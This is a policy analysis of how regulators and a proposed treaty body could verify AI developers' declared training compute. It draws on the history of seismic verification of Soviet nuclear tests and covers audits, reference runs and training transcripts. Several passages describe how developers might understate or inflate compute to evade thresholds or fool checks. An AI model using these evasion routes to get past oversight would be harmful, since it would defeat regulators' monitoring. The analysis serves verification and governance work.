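An invented run shows how far the EU and California rules can diverge. A developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 25 trillion tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and spends another 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. Five trillion of the tokens are synthetic. A larger model that the company never released, with a trillion active parameters, generated 25 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best fifth. At two operations per parameter for each token, the generation took

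2 × 10¹² × 25 × 10¹² = 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Part of the work | FLOP | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | not mentioned | counts |
| Training the larger model | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | not mentioned | left out |
| Lawful total | | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

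The developer can report 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to the Commission and still conclude, on a natural reading of SB 53, that the model is below California's threshold of 10²⁶. If it published the synthetic data, its EU total would apparently fall to 9.0 × 10²⁵ as well, although the model would be the same. Neither total includes the 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for the larger model, though that compute probably explains much of the smaller model's performance.

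A difference of this size has little effect on a baseline. The two totals differ by 0.19 on the logarithmic scale, which corresponds to 1.9 points in the invented registry. If the totals differed by the same ratio for every entry, and D and E declared under the EU rule while the other three declared under California's, the fitted slope would fall from 10 to 9.5 and no residual would exceed 0.8 points.

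The gap can be far larger when a model learns mainly from material it generates itself. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move during self-play took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the parameter updates would capture less than a five-hundredth of the total. They would count the self-play, because its results depend on the state of the model in training, but would leave out synthetic data that could also be used to train other models. The Commission counts such data if it is private. As reinforcement learning takes up more of the compute, choices about what to count will move models further along the compute axis.

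A registry can avoid most of this trouble by storing the components separately. A verifier could then add up the same components for every model, whatever the law in the developer's country requires.

### Why a developer might declare too little

The obvious motive for under-reporting compute is to avoid a threshold, and a developer slightly above the threshold gains the most from doing so. A company whose model took 10²⁷ FLOP would have to hide 99% of that compute to avoid the EU threshold, and the model's performance would make the claim hard to believe.

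A developer might also want to conceal a particular training run, such as that of an unreleased teacher. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping the teacher in-house doesn't necessarily put it outside the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is on the market if the developer uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. An honest declaration for the student would include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, and a large entry there would lead regulators to ask which model generated the data. A developer hiding the teacher would therefore have a reason to understate the student's compute too.

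A company can also use a low figure, even a true one, to advertise efficient methods, as the attention to DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost showed. This motive applies mainly to public statements, since customers don't see confidential notifications. But a company that has advertised a low figure can't easily give the regulator a higher one for the same work.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing advanced AI, describes under-reporting planned compute as perhaps the least worrying form of evasion, because large-scale training is hard to hide and authorities can identify the sites. This is a good argument where the concern is secret data centres, but it is weaker where a developer trains in a known data centre and records part of the work as experiments or as another model's training, since the building and its power consumption look the same from outside.

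### Why a developer might declare too much

A high figure can impress investors and governments, particularly where people take compute as a measure of national strength. It can also hide distillation. In the earlier distillation example, D's developer could declare 10²⁶ FLOP instead of the true 10²⁵, which would put its model exactly on the true line and make the declared compute seem to explain its performance. This would be especially useful to a company accused of copying a rival. Exaggerating has little downside if the model is already well above the legal threshold, but the developer must own or rent enough chips to make the figure credible.

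A threshold that adjusts automatically would give developers a further motive to overstate their compute. Erben and colleagues discuss setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run and warn that leading developers could then influence it through what they disclose. If the largest run took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵. The developer of that run could raise the threshold to 1.5 × 10²⁶ by claiming 1.5 × 10²⁷, which would free its own mid-sized models from regulation.

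These motives are inferences from what developers stand to gain. The public record shows developers withholding figures, choosing which ones to release, and quoting the cost of a final run without the cost of the research behind it. It contains no established case of a developer giving a regulator a false compute figure. But the EU's powers to investigate are only a few months old, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that declarations are accurate.

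### Bunching below a threshold

If crossing a threshold is burdensome, some companies will stop just short of it. Economists call this bunching, and look for more cases than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. With training compute, bunching can arise in two ways that affect the curve differently.

Some developers may really train smaller models. Their declarations are true and their models lie on the baseline, so the only effect is that many points fall just below 10²⁵ FLOP and few just above. Others may train past the threshold and report a total just below it. Suppose four models in the invented registry took 1.2, 2, 3 and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and all four developers declare 9.9 × 10²⁴. The models score 60.8, 63.0, 64.8 and 67.0, while the true line predicts 60.0 for the declared figure. Only the last model is more than 5 points above the prediction, the level for an inquiry.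 If the baseline were instead a curve flexible enough to follow the data, it would bulge upwards just below the threshold, and a model with an accurate declaration there would look weak.

The verifier can look for false bunching in the group even when it can't identify the individual models. The four residuals average 3.9 points, whereas those for models further from the threshold should average about zero. Residuals for real models vary much more than those in the registry. If their standard deviation is 6.3 points, equivalent to the 0.63 for the main developers, the verifier would need about 16 such models for an average of 3.9 to be 2.5 standard errors above zero.

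Even then, it couldn't be sure, because the developers with the most efficient methods can most easily build a competitive model without crossing the threshold. Honestly declared models just below it may therefore also be better than average for their compute. The 30% tolerance by itself also allows a little bunching, worth up to 1.1 points.

Public estimates are too imprecise to show whether bunching has begun at 10²⁵ FLOP, since an error of a factor of three would hide a cluster only 30% wide, and the Commission's figures are confidential. The leading developers are so far past the threshold that they have little reason to aim for it, but smaller developers are now reaching it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed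 to an update.

The Commission's priorities for 2026 included reviewing the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶ FLOP, as Erben and colleagues recommend, any bunching would probably move to the new threshold. Developers would no longer have to notify the Commission of new models between the old and new thresholds, so it would stop automatically receiving figures for a tenfold range of compute.

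### Penalties, audits and whistleblowers

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission can fine companies for intentional or negligent breaches of the act, and for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay €600 million.

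California's penalties are much smaller, reaching $1 million (BillTrack50), and the state's attorney general enforces them (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Erben and colleagues equate 10²⁵ FLOP with about $7 million in training costs. At that rate, the smallest run that SB 53 covers would cost about $70 million, and the maximum penalty would be less than 2% of that.

The deterrent also depends on the chance of discovery. If a false declaration had a 1% chance of being discovered, the expected fine for the €20 billion company would be €6 million. A residual raises that chance only slightly, because many honestly declared models are just as far above the line. *Certified Safe* proposes random or routine audits of large data centres. These would help most if auditors could see which training run used which chips, not just how many chips were on the site.

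A developer could hide a large understatement of its compute only if many employees kept quiet, because engineers schedule the chips, finance staff pay for them, and researchers see the token counts. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, as Mätzler reports, and SB 53 protects employees who report violations. A single insider with copies of the training logs could expose an understatement even if every other developer had understated its compute by the same factor, a case that comparing scores with declarations cannot detect.

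## Soviet nuclear tests: how a treaty corrected a disputed calibration curve

The closest historical parallel to a disputed compute baseline comes from nuclear arms control. In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons from March 31, 1976. A kiloton is roughly the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. American officials had no access to the Soviet test sites, so they estimated each test's yield (its explosive energy) from the seismic waves it sent through the Earth. They used a fitted line:

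magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield)

Magnitude is the logarithm of the size of the seismic waves, corrected for distance, and foreign stations can measure it without the testing country's help. It corresponds to capability in a compute baseline, and yield corresponds to training compute. To fit the line relating magnitude to yield, the Americans needed explosions of known yield. They had their own tests, mostly in Nevada, and some French ones.

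### One magnitude, two yields

The main Soviet test site, Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits seismic waves well. The rock under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the waves' energy, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. The effect is strongest for P waves, the compression waves that pass through the Earth's interior and analysts routinely used to estimate yields. The same explosion therefore has a larger P-wave magnitude in Kazakhstan than in Nevada.

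The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) gives a line for each site, from a time when seismologists knew yields at both:

Nevada: magnitude = 3.87 + 0.86 × log₁₀(yield)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.77 × log₁₀(yield)

A test of exactly 150 kilotons at Semipalatinsk has a magnitude of 4.45 + 0.77 × 2.176 = 6.126. An analyst who put that magnitude into the Nevada line would get

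log₁₀(yield) = (6.126 − 3.87) ÷ 0.86 = 2.623, so yield = 420 kilotons

A legal test would appear to be nearly three times the limit. The exact error depends on the Nevada line, which is extrapolated here beyond the tests used to fit it. *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) has a line for large Nevada explosions that gives about 510 kilotons for the same magnitude.

In principle, the remedy was to subtract a fixed amount, called the bias correction, from every Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada line to estimate yield. The table shows the yield that the National Research Council's lines would give for a true 150-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk, under corrections that figured in the dispute.

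| Bias correction | Apparent yield (kilotons) |
|---|---|
| None | 420 |
| 0.20 | 246 |
| 0.35 | 164 |
| 0.45 | 126 |

So a quarter of a magnitude unit separates a serious violation from a test well under the limit. The two lines also have different slopes, so no single correction works for every test. They are 0.38 magnitude units apart at 150 kilotons and 0.58 at 1 kiloton.

### The accusations and the seismologists' reply

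Seismologists had found the bias by the early 1970s, according to Evernden and Marsh. Evernden had done some of that work himself. He and Marsh write that the US government accepted the bias only in 1977 and then, without ever giving its reasons, chose a correction of 0.2 when the evidence already pointed to at least 0.4 for Semipalatinsk.

The largest magnitudes at Semipalatinsk rose from 5.8 to 6.2 in the years after the limit took effect. Some Americans assumed that the first tests had reached the 150-kiloton limit, which would put the later ones far over it. They claimed yields of 260 to 800 kilotons, according to the Geophysical Institute's *nuclear test detection*. In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty.

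The seismologists who disagreed also used surface waves, which travel along the Earth's outer layers and largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. A single line relating surface-wave magnitude to yield therefore works for hard rock almost anywhere. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada P-wave line gave yields three to four times as large as those from surface waves. Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes of Columbia University concluded that the seven largest Soviet tests from 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons.

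This was a much better cross-check than comparing the two ways of counting an AI developer's compute, because the rock that distorted one measurement hardly affected the other. An explosion can still distort the surface waves by releasing stress stored in the rock, but other evidence also pointed to a large bias. Hot rock delays P waves as well as weakening them, and Evernden and Marsh report that arrival times from a station at Semipalatinsk imply a correction of 0.45. Routine Soviet bulletins had printed those times for decades.

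Intelligence about Soviet missiles provided a check from outside seismology. American agencies had estimated that new Soviet warheads had yields of 300 to 600 kilotons. A correction of 0.2 gave yields of 600 to 800 kilotons for five large tests held at the Arctic site of Novaya Zemlya before the limit, but no known Soviet warhead was that size. A correction of 0.35 gave 400 to 500 kilotons for the same tests.

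This was enough to reject the highest estimates, but not to show that every test was legal. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh estimated that the five largest tests at Semipalatinsk averaged about 175 kilotons. They expected seismological details to explain the excess, but admitted that nobody had yet shown this.

Random error explains some apparent violations. If a country tests repeatedly at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about half of the estimates will fall above it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 could have central estimates above 150 kilotons, depending on the method. The same method put about as many American tests over the limit. The office concluded that the whole pattern of Soviet testing was consistent with compliance.

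### The calibration shots promised in 1974

The treaty's original protocol already called for each side to hand over geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions for every geophysically distinct testing area. Analysts could then fit a separate line to each area instead of using one from Nevada.

For 14 years this did not change the estimates, because the exchange would begin only once both countries had ratified the treaty. The US Senate delayed ratification, partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough, so the data that would have reduced that doubt remained unavailable.

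The protocol also gave neither side a way to check the other's calibration yields, so many experts questioned how useful they were. Suppose the Soviet Union had fired two calibration shots of 200 kilotons and declared 100 for each. Analysts would have drawn the line too high, and every later test would have looked half its true size. A 300-kiloton test would have been estimated at 150 kilotons. Comparing Soviet tests with one another would not have revealed the error. A compute baseline has the same flaw if its developers all understate their figures by the same factor.

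### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. For this Joint Verification Experiment, the two sides agreed in advance that both explosions would be between 100 and 150 kilotons. The American test, Kearsarge, took place in Nevada, and the Soviet test took place on September 14 at Shagan River, part of the Semipalatinsk site.

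The American technique, CORRTEX, measures the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the device's hole and lower an electrical cable into it. As the shock wave spreads, it crushes the cable and short-circuits it at points ever closer to the surface. Instruments above ground record how fast the intact length shrinks, and a larger explosion shortens it faster. The Office of Technology Assessment reports a claimed accuracy of a factor of 1.3 for yields above 50 kilotons, meaning that the true yield lies within that factor of the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. An error of one metre in the distance between the holes changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons.

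Both governments kept the results secret, but the New York Times reported that the American team had measured 115 kilotons at Shagan River and the Soviet team 122. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, got 113 kilotons using calibration curves from before the experiment. The 0.2 correction of 1977 would have put a test of that size at about 200 kilotons.

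So the experiment hardly changed the seismologists' estimates. It showed that their calibration line was at about the right height, and it was the first evidence for this that did not depend on a yield Moscow had declared. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), its success led to the treaty's ratification on December 11, 1990.

The measurement still depended on the Soviets, who supplied the device and admitted the foreign team and its equipment. Interpreting the cable data also requires some knowledge of the rock, although the method the Reagan administration had proposed measures the shock wave at the stage when the type of rock matters least.

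The location of the shot also mattered, because P waves leave some parts of Shagan River stronger than others. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, found that explosions of equal yield have magnitudes 0.145 lower in the northeast of the site than in the southwest, which corresponds to a factor of 1.5 in yield on his magnitude-yield line. If analysts had calibrated the whole site with one shot in the southwest, they would have estimated the yield of a test of about 230 kilotons in the northeast as 150 kilotons.

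Foreign seismologists could detect this difference remotely by comparing P waves with Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. An array of instruments in Norway had recorded Lg waves from many Soviet tests. Ringdal (1989) found the same pattern when he compared P-wave magnitudes with yields the Soviet Union had released.

### The 1990 protocol and the published yields

A new protocol in 1990 gave each side a standing right to do what the experiment had allowed once. Each could take its own hydrodynamic (shock-wave) and seismic measurements of any test the other planned above 50 kilotons, and could inspect on site any test planned above 35 kilotons. The protocol also provided for exchanging geological data.

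The testing country still decided whether these rights applied, because they depended on the yield it planned. But the calibrated line limited how far it could understate that yield without being caught. If it announced a 200-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk as 45 kilotons to avoid the yield measurements, the magnitude would be half a unit higher than the National Research Council's line predicted for 45 kilotons, and foreign stations would detect the difference at once.

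The new rights had little immediate effect on the estimates. In December 1991 Sykes wrote that the 1988 explosion was still the only Soviet test whose yield outsiders had determined on site. The two governments had also exchanged the yields of five earlier tests at each site, but each had supplied the figures for its own tests, and those figures remained classified.

In 1989, Bocharov and other Soviet scientists added many more points by publishing the yields of a number of underground tests conducted in Kazakhstan between 1961 and 1972. These yields were also declarations. Although the tests predated the treaty, the Soviet Union still had a possible motive to understate their yields, because a line fitted to understated yields would make its later tests look smaller.

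Sykes therefore checked the published yields before relying on them. He fitted a line to explosions of announced yield in various parts of the world, adjusted their magnitudes for differences in the rock, and left the newly published figures out. The three largest of the new Shagan River yields fell very close to this line, and adding the new figures to the fit barely changed it. The line then came out as magnitude = 4.48 + 0.79 × log₁₀(yield), and Sykes used this version to estimate the yields of individual tests:

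| Soviet test at Shagan River | Published yield (kilotons) | Sykes's estimate (kilotons) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2, 1972 | 165 | 154 |
| December 10, 1972 | 140 | 138 |
| February 10, 1972 | 16 | 18 |

The estimates for the two large tests average results from P waves and Lg waves, while the estimate for the third uses only P waves. The stronger evidence is the agreement with the first line, which left out the newly published figures. Sykes concluded from this agreement that those figures must be nearly correct.

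His check still relied partly on Soviet declarations, because the first line included two peaceful explosions whose yields the Soviet Union had announced long before. He found that they mainly affected the slope and made little difference to the line between 100 and 150 kilotons. Ringdal and Marshall (1989) had calibrated the site from a single Soviet explosion in 1965 that left a crater, and their yields agreed with his to within about 15%. That explosion's approximate yield was also a Soviet figure, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a second on-site measurement would have been.

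With the better calibration line, only five tests between 1976 and mid-1988 had estimated yields above the 150-kiloton limit, and the highest was 170. Sykes judged all of them consistent with compliance, but conceded that his method could not rule out a breach of 10% or less. It could detect a large breach, since it put a Soviet test from July 1973, before the limit applied, at 193 kilotons, clearly above 150.

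The published data soon extended beyond Kazakhstan. *Multivariate Seismic Calibration for the Novaya Zemlya Test Site* (1992) reports that the Pentagon's research agency had obtained Soviet yields for more than 40 tests at the Arctic site.

### Why one measured explosion was enough

A single jointly measured explosion could settle much of the dispute because tests elsewhere had already shown roughly how steep the calibration curve should be, leaving its height as the open question. The remaining scatter was small. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that seismologists could measure large Soviet tests to within a factor of 1.5 or 1.6 without calibration, and 1.3 with it. Averaging measurements from several kinds of wave reduces random errors, but only calibration could remove an error common to all Soviet tests.

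The rock under Semipalatinsk also had not changed, so a measurement made in 1988 corrected the estimates for tests back to 1976. The Soviet offer to allow calibration was therefore some evidence that the government had not been cheating, because calibration would have helped expose a decade of violations.

The relation between training compute and capability is not stable in this way. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a central estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, an AI baseline would be off by a factor of 2.8 after about seven months, the same factor by which the uncorrected Nevada line overstated the yield of a 150-kiloton Soviet test. A treaty body could set the height of the curve for a particular time and set of methods by measuring a few training runs itself, but it would have to keep measuring new runs.

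The scatter is also far larger for AI models than for nuclear tests. Given the spread that Mertens and colleagues found among the main developers' models, an interval covering 95% of models would extend by a factor of about 17 in either direction, even if the curve were at exactly the right height. The Soviet Union could choose where on its site to test, but it could not change how the rock carried the seismic waves. An AI developer can change its training methods between models, including between a run that inspectors observe and one they don't.

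## A treaty body's own baseline: reference runs and audited declarations

Foreign inspectors settled much of the dispute over the yields of Soviet nuclear tests by measuring one explosion themselves. To do something similar for AI, a treaty body needs anchors (models whose compute it knows independently) and a legal right to obtain them. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans, would grant that right, although its drafters intended it for a different use.

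### The draft treaty's monitored band

The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and supervision, but developers could carry out smaller runs without telling anyone. Models that existed when the treaty took effect could receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. The ban starts well below the current frontier, since DeepSeek-V3 alone took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make the same compute go further.

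Before a run in the monitored band, the developer would have to give the treaty body all its training code, all its training data, and an estimate of the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would approve the run in writing and check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. The treaty body could also demand copies of the model during training and at the end. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a declared facility, where inspectors could measure power use and rerun declared workloads. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

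Article XIII would then let the treaty body test the models from this band, for the stated purpose of deciding whether the thresholds need revising. According to the commentary, the tests would show what capabilities different amounts of training compute can produce, so the treaty body would notice if methods kept improving despite the ban on research into them.

That amounts to a capability-per-compute baseline. The band would provide the reference points that public databases lack, though Scher and colleagues do not propose using the baseline to check declarations.

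The ban also makes the verifier's task easier. No developer could lawfully declare more than 10²⁴ FLOP for a new model, so anchors in the band would cover most of the figures that matter. The verifier would need to extend the curve beyond 10²⁴ only to estimate the size of a hidden run. A treaty with a looser limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have this advantage only if its inspectors supervised runs of that size.

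### Building a stock of anchors

The best anchor is a reference run that the treaty body carries out itself. Such runs are cheap in this band. At $7 million per 10²⁵ FLOP, the price that Erben and colleagues use, a run of 10²² FLOP costs about $7,000 and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about $700,000. Five runs spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from the smaller size to the larger would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $1 million of chip time. A thousand H100s at 40% utilization could finish the largest run in 29 days.

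The treaty body would need a series of reference runs for each of several training recipes, because the return on compute differs between recipes. It would also need engineers and data, which would probably cost more than the chips. It could supplement its own runs with three other kinds of reference point.

| Source of the anchor | What the treaty body knows | What could still mislead it |
|---|---|---|
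| Its own reference run | Everything | Its methods may be worse than developers' |
| A developer's run that inspectors observe | Code, data, chips and duration | The data may contain help from a stronger model |
| A model with a complete open training record | Whatever the developer recorded | The record may be incomplete |
| An audited declaration | Chip-hours, power use and a sample of the training | The logs may omit earlier work |

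A developer that knows its run will become an anchor has a reason to make the model unusually good, because that would raise the curve and leave room to hide compute later. A poor model would lower the curve and make the developer's later models look suspicious. In the invented registry, a curve that is 5 points too high would let a developer understate its next run about threefold with no residual. Inspectors could not tell from counting chips whether a reference model had secretly learned from a stronger one, so they also need the right to examine training data, which the draft gives them.

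An open training record is also a declaration, but outsiders can test it. If a developer publishes its data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model), anyone can rerun parts of the training and compare the results. The treaty body should accept the model as an anchor only after such tests.

The treaty body then fits the curve only to anchors and compares declared models with it. If an anchor comes from the developer of a suspect model, or learned from that developer's models, the treaty body removes the anchor and refits the curve before judging the suspect model.

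### Two anchors in the five-model registry

When all five developers in the registry declared a third of their true compute, no analysis of the declarations could reveal the understatement. Suppose the treaty body trains two reference models, with 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and they score 30 and 50 points, which puts them on the true line. The table compares those scores with the scores predicted from the declarations, first for the threefold understatement and then for the earlier example in which the understatement grew with size.

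| Reference run | Score | Prediction if everyone declares a third | Prediction if understatement grows with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 30 | 34.8 | 28.9 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 50 | 54.8 | 51.1 |

In the first case, both reference models score 4.8 points below the prediction. Since 10 points correspond to a factor of ten, the gap is a factor of 10^0.48, or about three. In the second case, the smaller model scores 1.1 points above the prediction and the larger one 1.1 points below, so the declared line must be too steep. A single reference model would not have been enough to tell the two cases apart.

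Each of the five declared models now has a residual of 4.8 points from the line through the anchors. The threshold for an inquiry is 5, so the verifier would not question any of them individually. It should therefore also test the group's average residual.

Two reference runs are enough here only because the scores have no scatter. Suppose instead that 100 declared models scatter around their line by 6.3 points, the spread Mertens and colleagues found, and that reference models scatter by 3 points. A common gap of 4.8 points would then be only 2.2 standard errors from zero with two reference runs, compared with 4.2 with ten.

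### Auditing a random sample

Reference runs show whether declarations are wrong on average, but identifying which developers' declarations are wrong requires audits. A treaty body can't audit every model, but it can choose some at random after the developers have filed their figures. In a large registry where a tenth of the declarations are false, 29 random audits have a 95% chance of including at least one false one. If only one declaration in a hundred is false, the same chance requires about 300 audits.

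Random audits are therefore poor at catching a single developer that understates its compute, but if every developer does so, any audit will reveal it. Residuals are better for catching a single developer, whose model stands out from the curve, but they don't reveal a practice common to all developers. A treaty body needs both methods, and it should audit large models more often because a false figure matters most there.

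An audit of compute can start from the hardware. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would know which chips were in each facility, and power measurements would show when they were working. Inspectors could then rerun part of the declared training to measure how fast it goes:

training compute = measured chip-hours × operations per chip-hour in the rerun

With a measured speed, the auditor no longer has to assume a utilization rate. But the equipment is not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists suitable power sensors among the open research problems, along with methods for predicting a workload's utilization and power use.

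The auditor also has to establish that those chip-hours went into the declared run and that no other chip-hours did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting" for this purpose. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, and inspectors verify it partly by rerunning a sample of the work. The operator then shows that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a banned run. The reruns would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, and no such data centre exists yet.

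In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) worked out a version of audited declarations for AI companies that agree to slow their research. Each company would log the chip-hours, user and purpose of every workload, publish the totals (perhaps every two weeks), and have a third party audit them. They think a determined company could evade the basic method, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

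Their figure concerns how a company divides its compute between activities, but it gives an idea of what accounting could achieve. Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If 6% of that is unexplained, the gap is 432,000 chip-hours, enough for about 6 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% utilization. That is below the draft treaty's limit for a single run, but two months of such gaps would exceed it. For a company with a million chips, the unexplained compute in one month could amount to 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Accounting at that precision could rule out a banned run at a medium-sized site over a few weeks, but not across a large company over a year.

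### Training transcripts

A training transcript can supplement hardware records of how much computing took place by showing what that computing produced. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud presented the idea in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives the verifier its training data in order, its code and a series of checkpoints. The verifier can repeat the training between two checkpoints and check whether the result is close to the second. Repeating the whole run would take far too much computing to do routinely, so Choi and colleagues looked for a less demanding test that they could apply to every segment.

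They found that a model remembers best what it has just read. They measured memorization as

memorization = average loss on text outside the training data − loss on the training text

In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, memorization of a segment of training data was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. If a developer invents a checkpoint, or claims to have trained on data it skipped, this peak is missing or weaker. The verifier needs only a small sample of each segment to check for the peak.

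The tests can add as little as 1.3% to the compute of the original run. For a run at the draft treaty's limit, that would cost about $9,000. But the verifier must see the data and the model's weights, which the draft treaty already allows in the monitored band.

Choi and colleagues say that their methods for checking transcripts defeat all the attacks published at the time but are not provably robust, and that a check that uses little compute will almost certainly miss small changes to the data. They also tested the methods on models far smaller than those at the frontier. A developer that understates its compute would usually be hiding extra training, so a treaty body should first establish how reliably the tests detect data that is missing from the transcript.

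### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Many developers would refuse to show anyone their data and weights. They could instead use zero-knowledge proofs, which prove cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design and estimates its overhead at only 2% to 10%. The developer first publishes a digital fingerprint of its training plan, data and initial weights. During training, its chips publish fingerprints of intermediate results, while the auditor's own devices record fingerprints of the traffic between servers. The auditor then picks steps at random, and the developer recomputes them and proves that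 the planned procedure produced both the published results and the recorded traffic. The developer could also prove continuously that the run had stayed below a compute threshold.

Most of the overhead comes from making the training repeatable bit for bit, because chips normally add numbers in varying order and round them differently each time. This slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight chips by 1.6% to 8.2%. The total overhead for a large run is an extrapolation, since nobody has built the full system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working demonstration to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems.

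Their design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. It does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it excludes many current frontier models. Each proof also covers only one training run, so if a model learned from a teacher model, the teacher's training would need its own proof.

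Transcripts would be simpler than zero-knowledge proofs in the draft treaty's monitored band, where inspectors already see everything. The proofs would be more useful under a treaty that allowed larger runs and gave inspectors less access.

### Testing every model the same way

A baseline needs comparable scores as well as trustworthy compute figures. The treaty body should run all the tests itself, with the same questions and the same limit on how much each model may compute before answering. It must also confirm that each model it tests is the one the developer trained or deployed. Scher and Thiergart suggest running evaluations in secure hardware that can check the code and weights, though they doubt that existing chips could resist a well-resourced state.

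Identical tests still favour models that have been trained on the test format. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems measured this effect in 56 base models, which lack the later training that turns models into assistants. For the same pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 scored 7 percentage points higher than older ones on the knowledge test MMLU and 19 points higher on the mathematics test GSM8K.

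The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to about half a point. To check the method, they gave some older models an artificial advantage by training them on the same kind of material, which raised their scores by 9 and 22 points. After further training for both groups, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

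Equal practice also made the scores follow compute more closely. The variation left unexplained by the fitted curve fell from 5.7% to 1.1% on MMLU and from 9.9% to 4.2% on GSM8K. If the models' log-compute had a standard deviation of about 1, the remaining scatter would be only 0.1 to 0.2 on the logarithmic compute scale. Mertens and colleagues found about 0.63 among the main developers' models, many of which had gone through different kinds of post-training. A treaty body that can obtain base models and test them after equal practice may therefore get a curve with much less scatter than a public leaderboard allows.

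The practice itself takes little compute. For a 70-billion-parameter model, three passes through the mathematics material use about 2.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below the draft treaty's lowest threshold.

Choosing the practice material is harder. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on 500 problems varied by more than 16% depending on the source. Two governments could easily disagree about which source was fair. Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one solved example. The model learns the format from it, then answers the test questions repeatedly, and training rewards the answer it gives most often. Changing the example moved the result by less than 1%.

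With this method, the 27-point average lead of specially trained mathematics models over their base model nearly disappeared, but models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Equal practice can therefore remove anomalies caused by familiarity with a test, but not those caused by a stronger teacher, which a verifier still has to distinguish from hidden compute.

### When the treaty body's recipes are worse

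One objection to reference runs is that a treaty body will not train models as efficiently as the leading companies do. If its recipes are half as efficient, its anchors will lie 3 points too low in the registry, and every honest developer will appear to have declared half its true compute. A gap between anchors and declarations can therefore mean either that all the developers are lying or that the treaty body trains less efficiently than they do.

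The treaty body could test whether it trains models less efficiently than developers do. It would take the code and data that several developers had submitted for monitored runs, repeat the training at a smaller scale, and compare the results with its own models. Observed runs serve the same purpose. If the declared models are still above the baseline curve after the treaty body corrects it for any inefficiency, that inefficiency no longer explains the gap.

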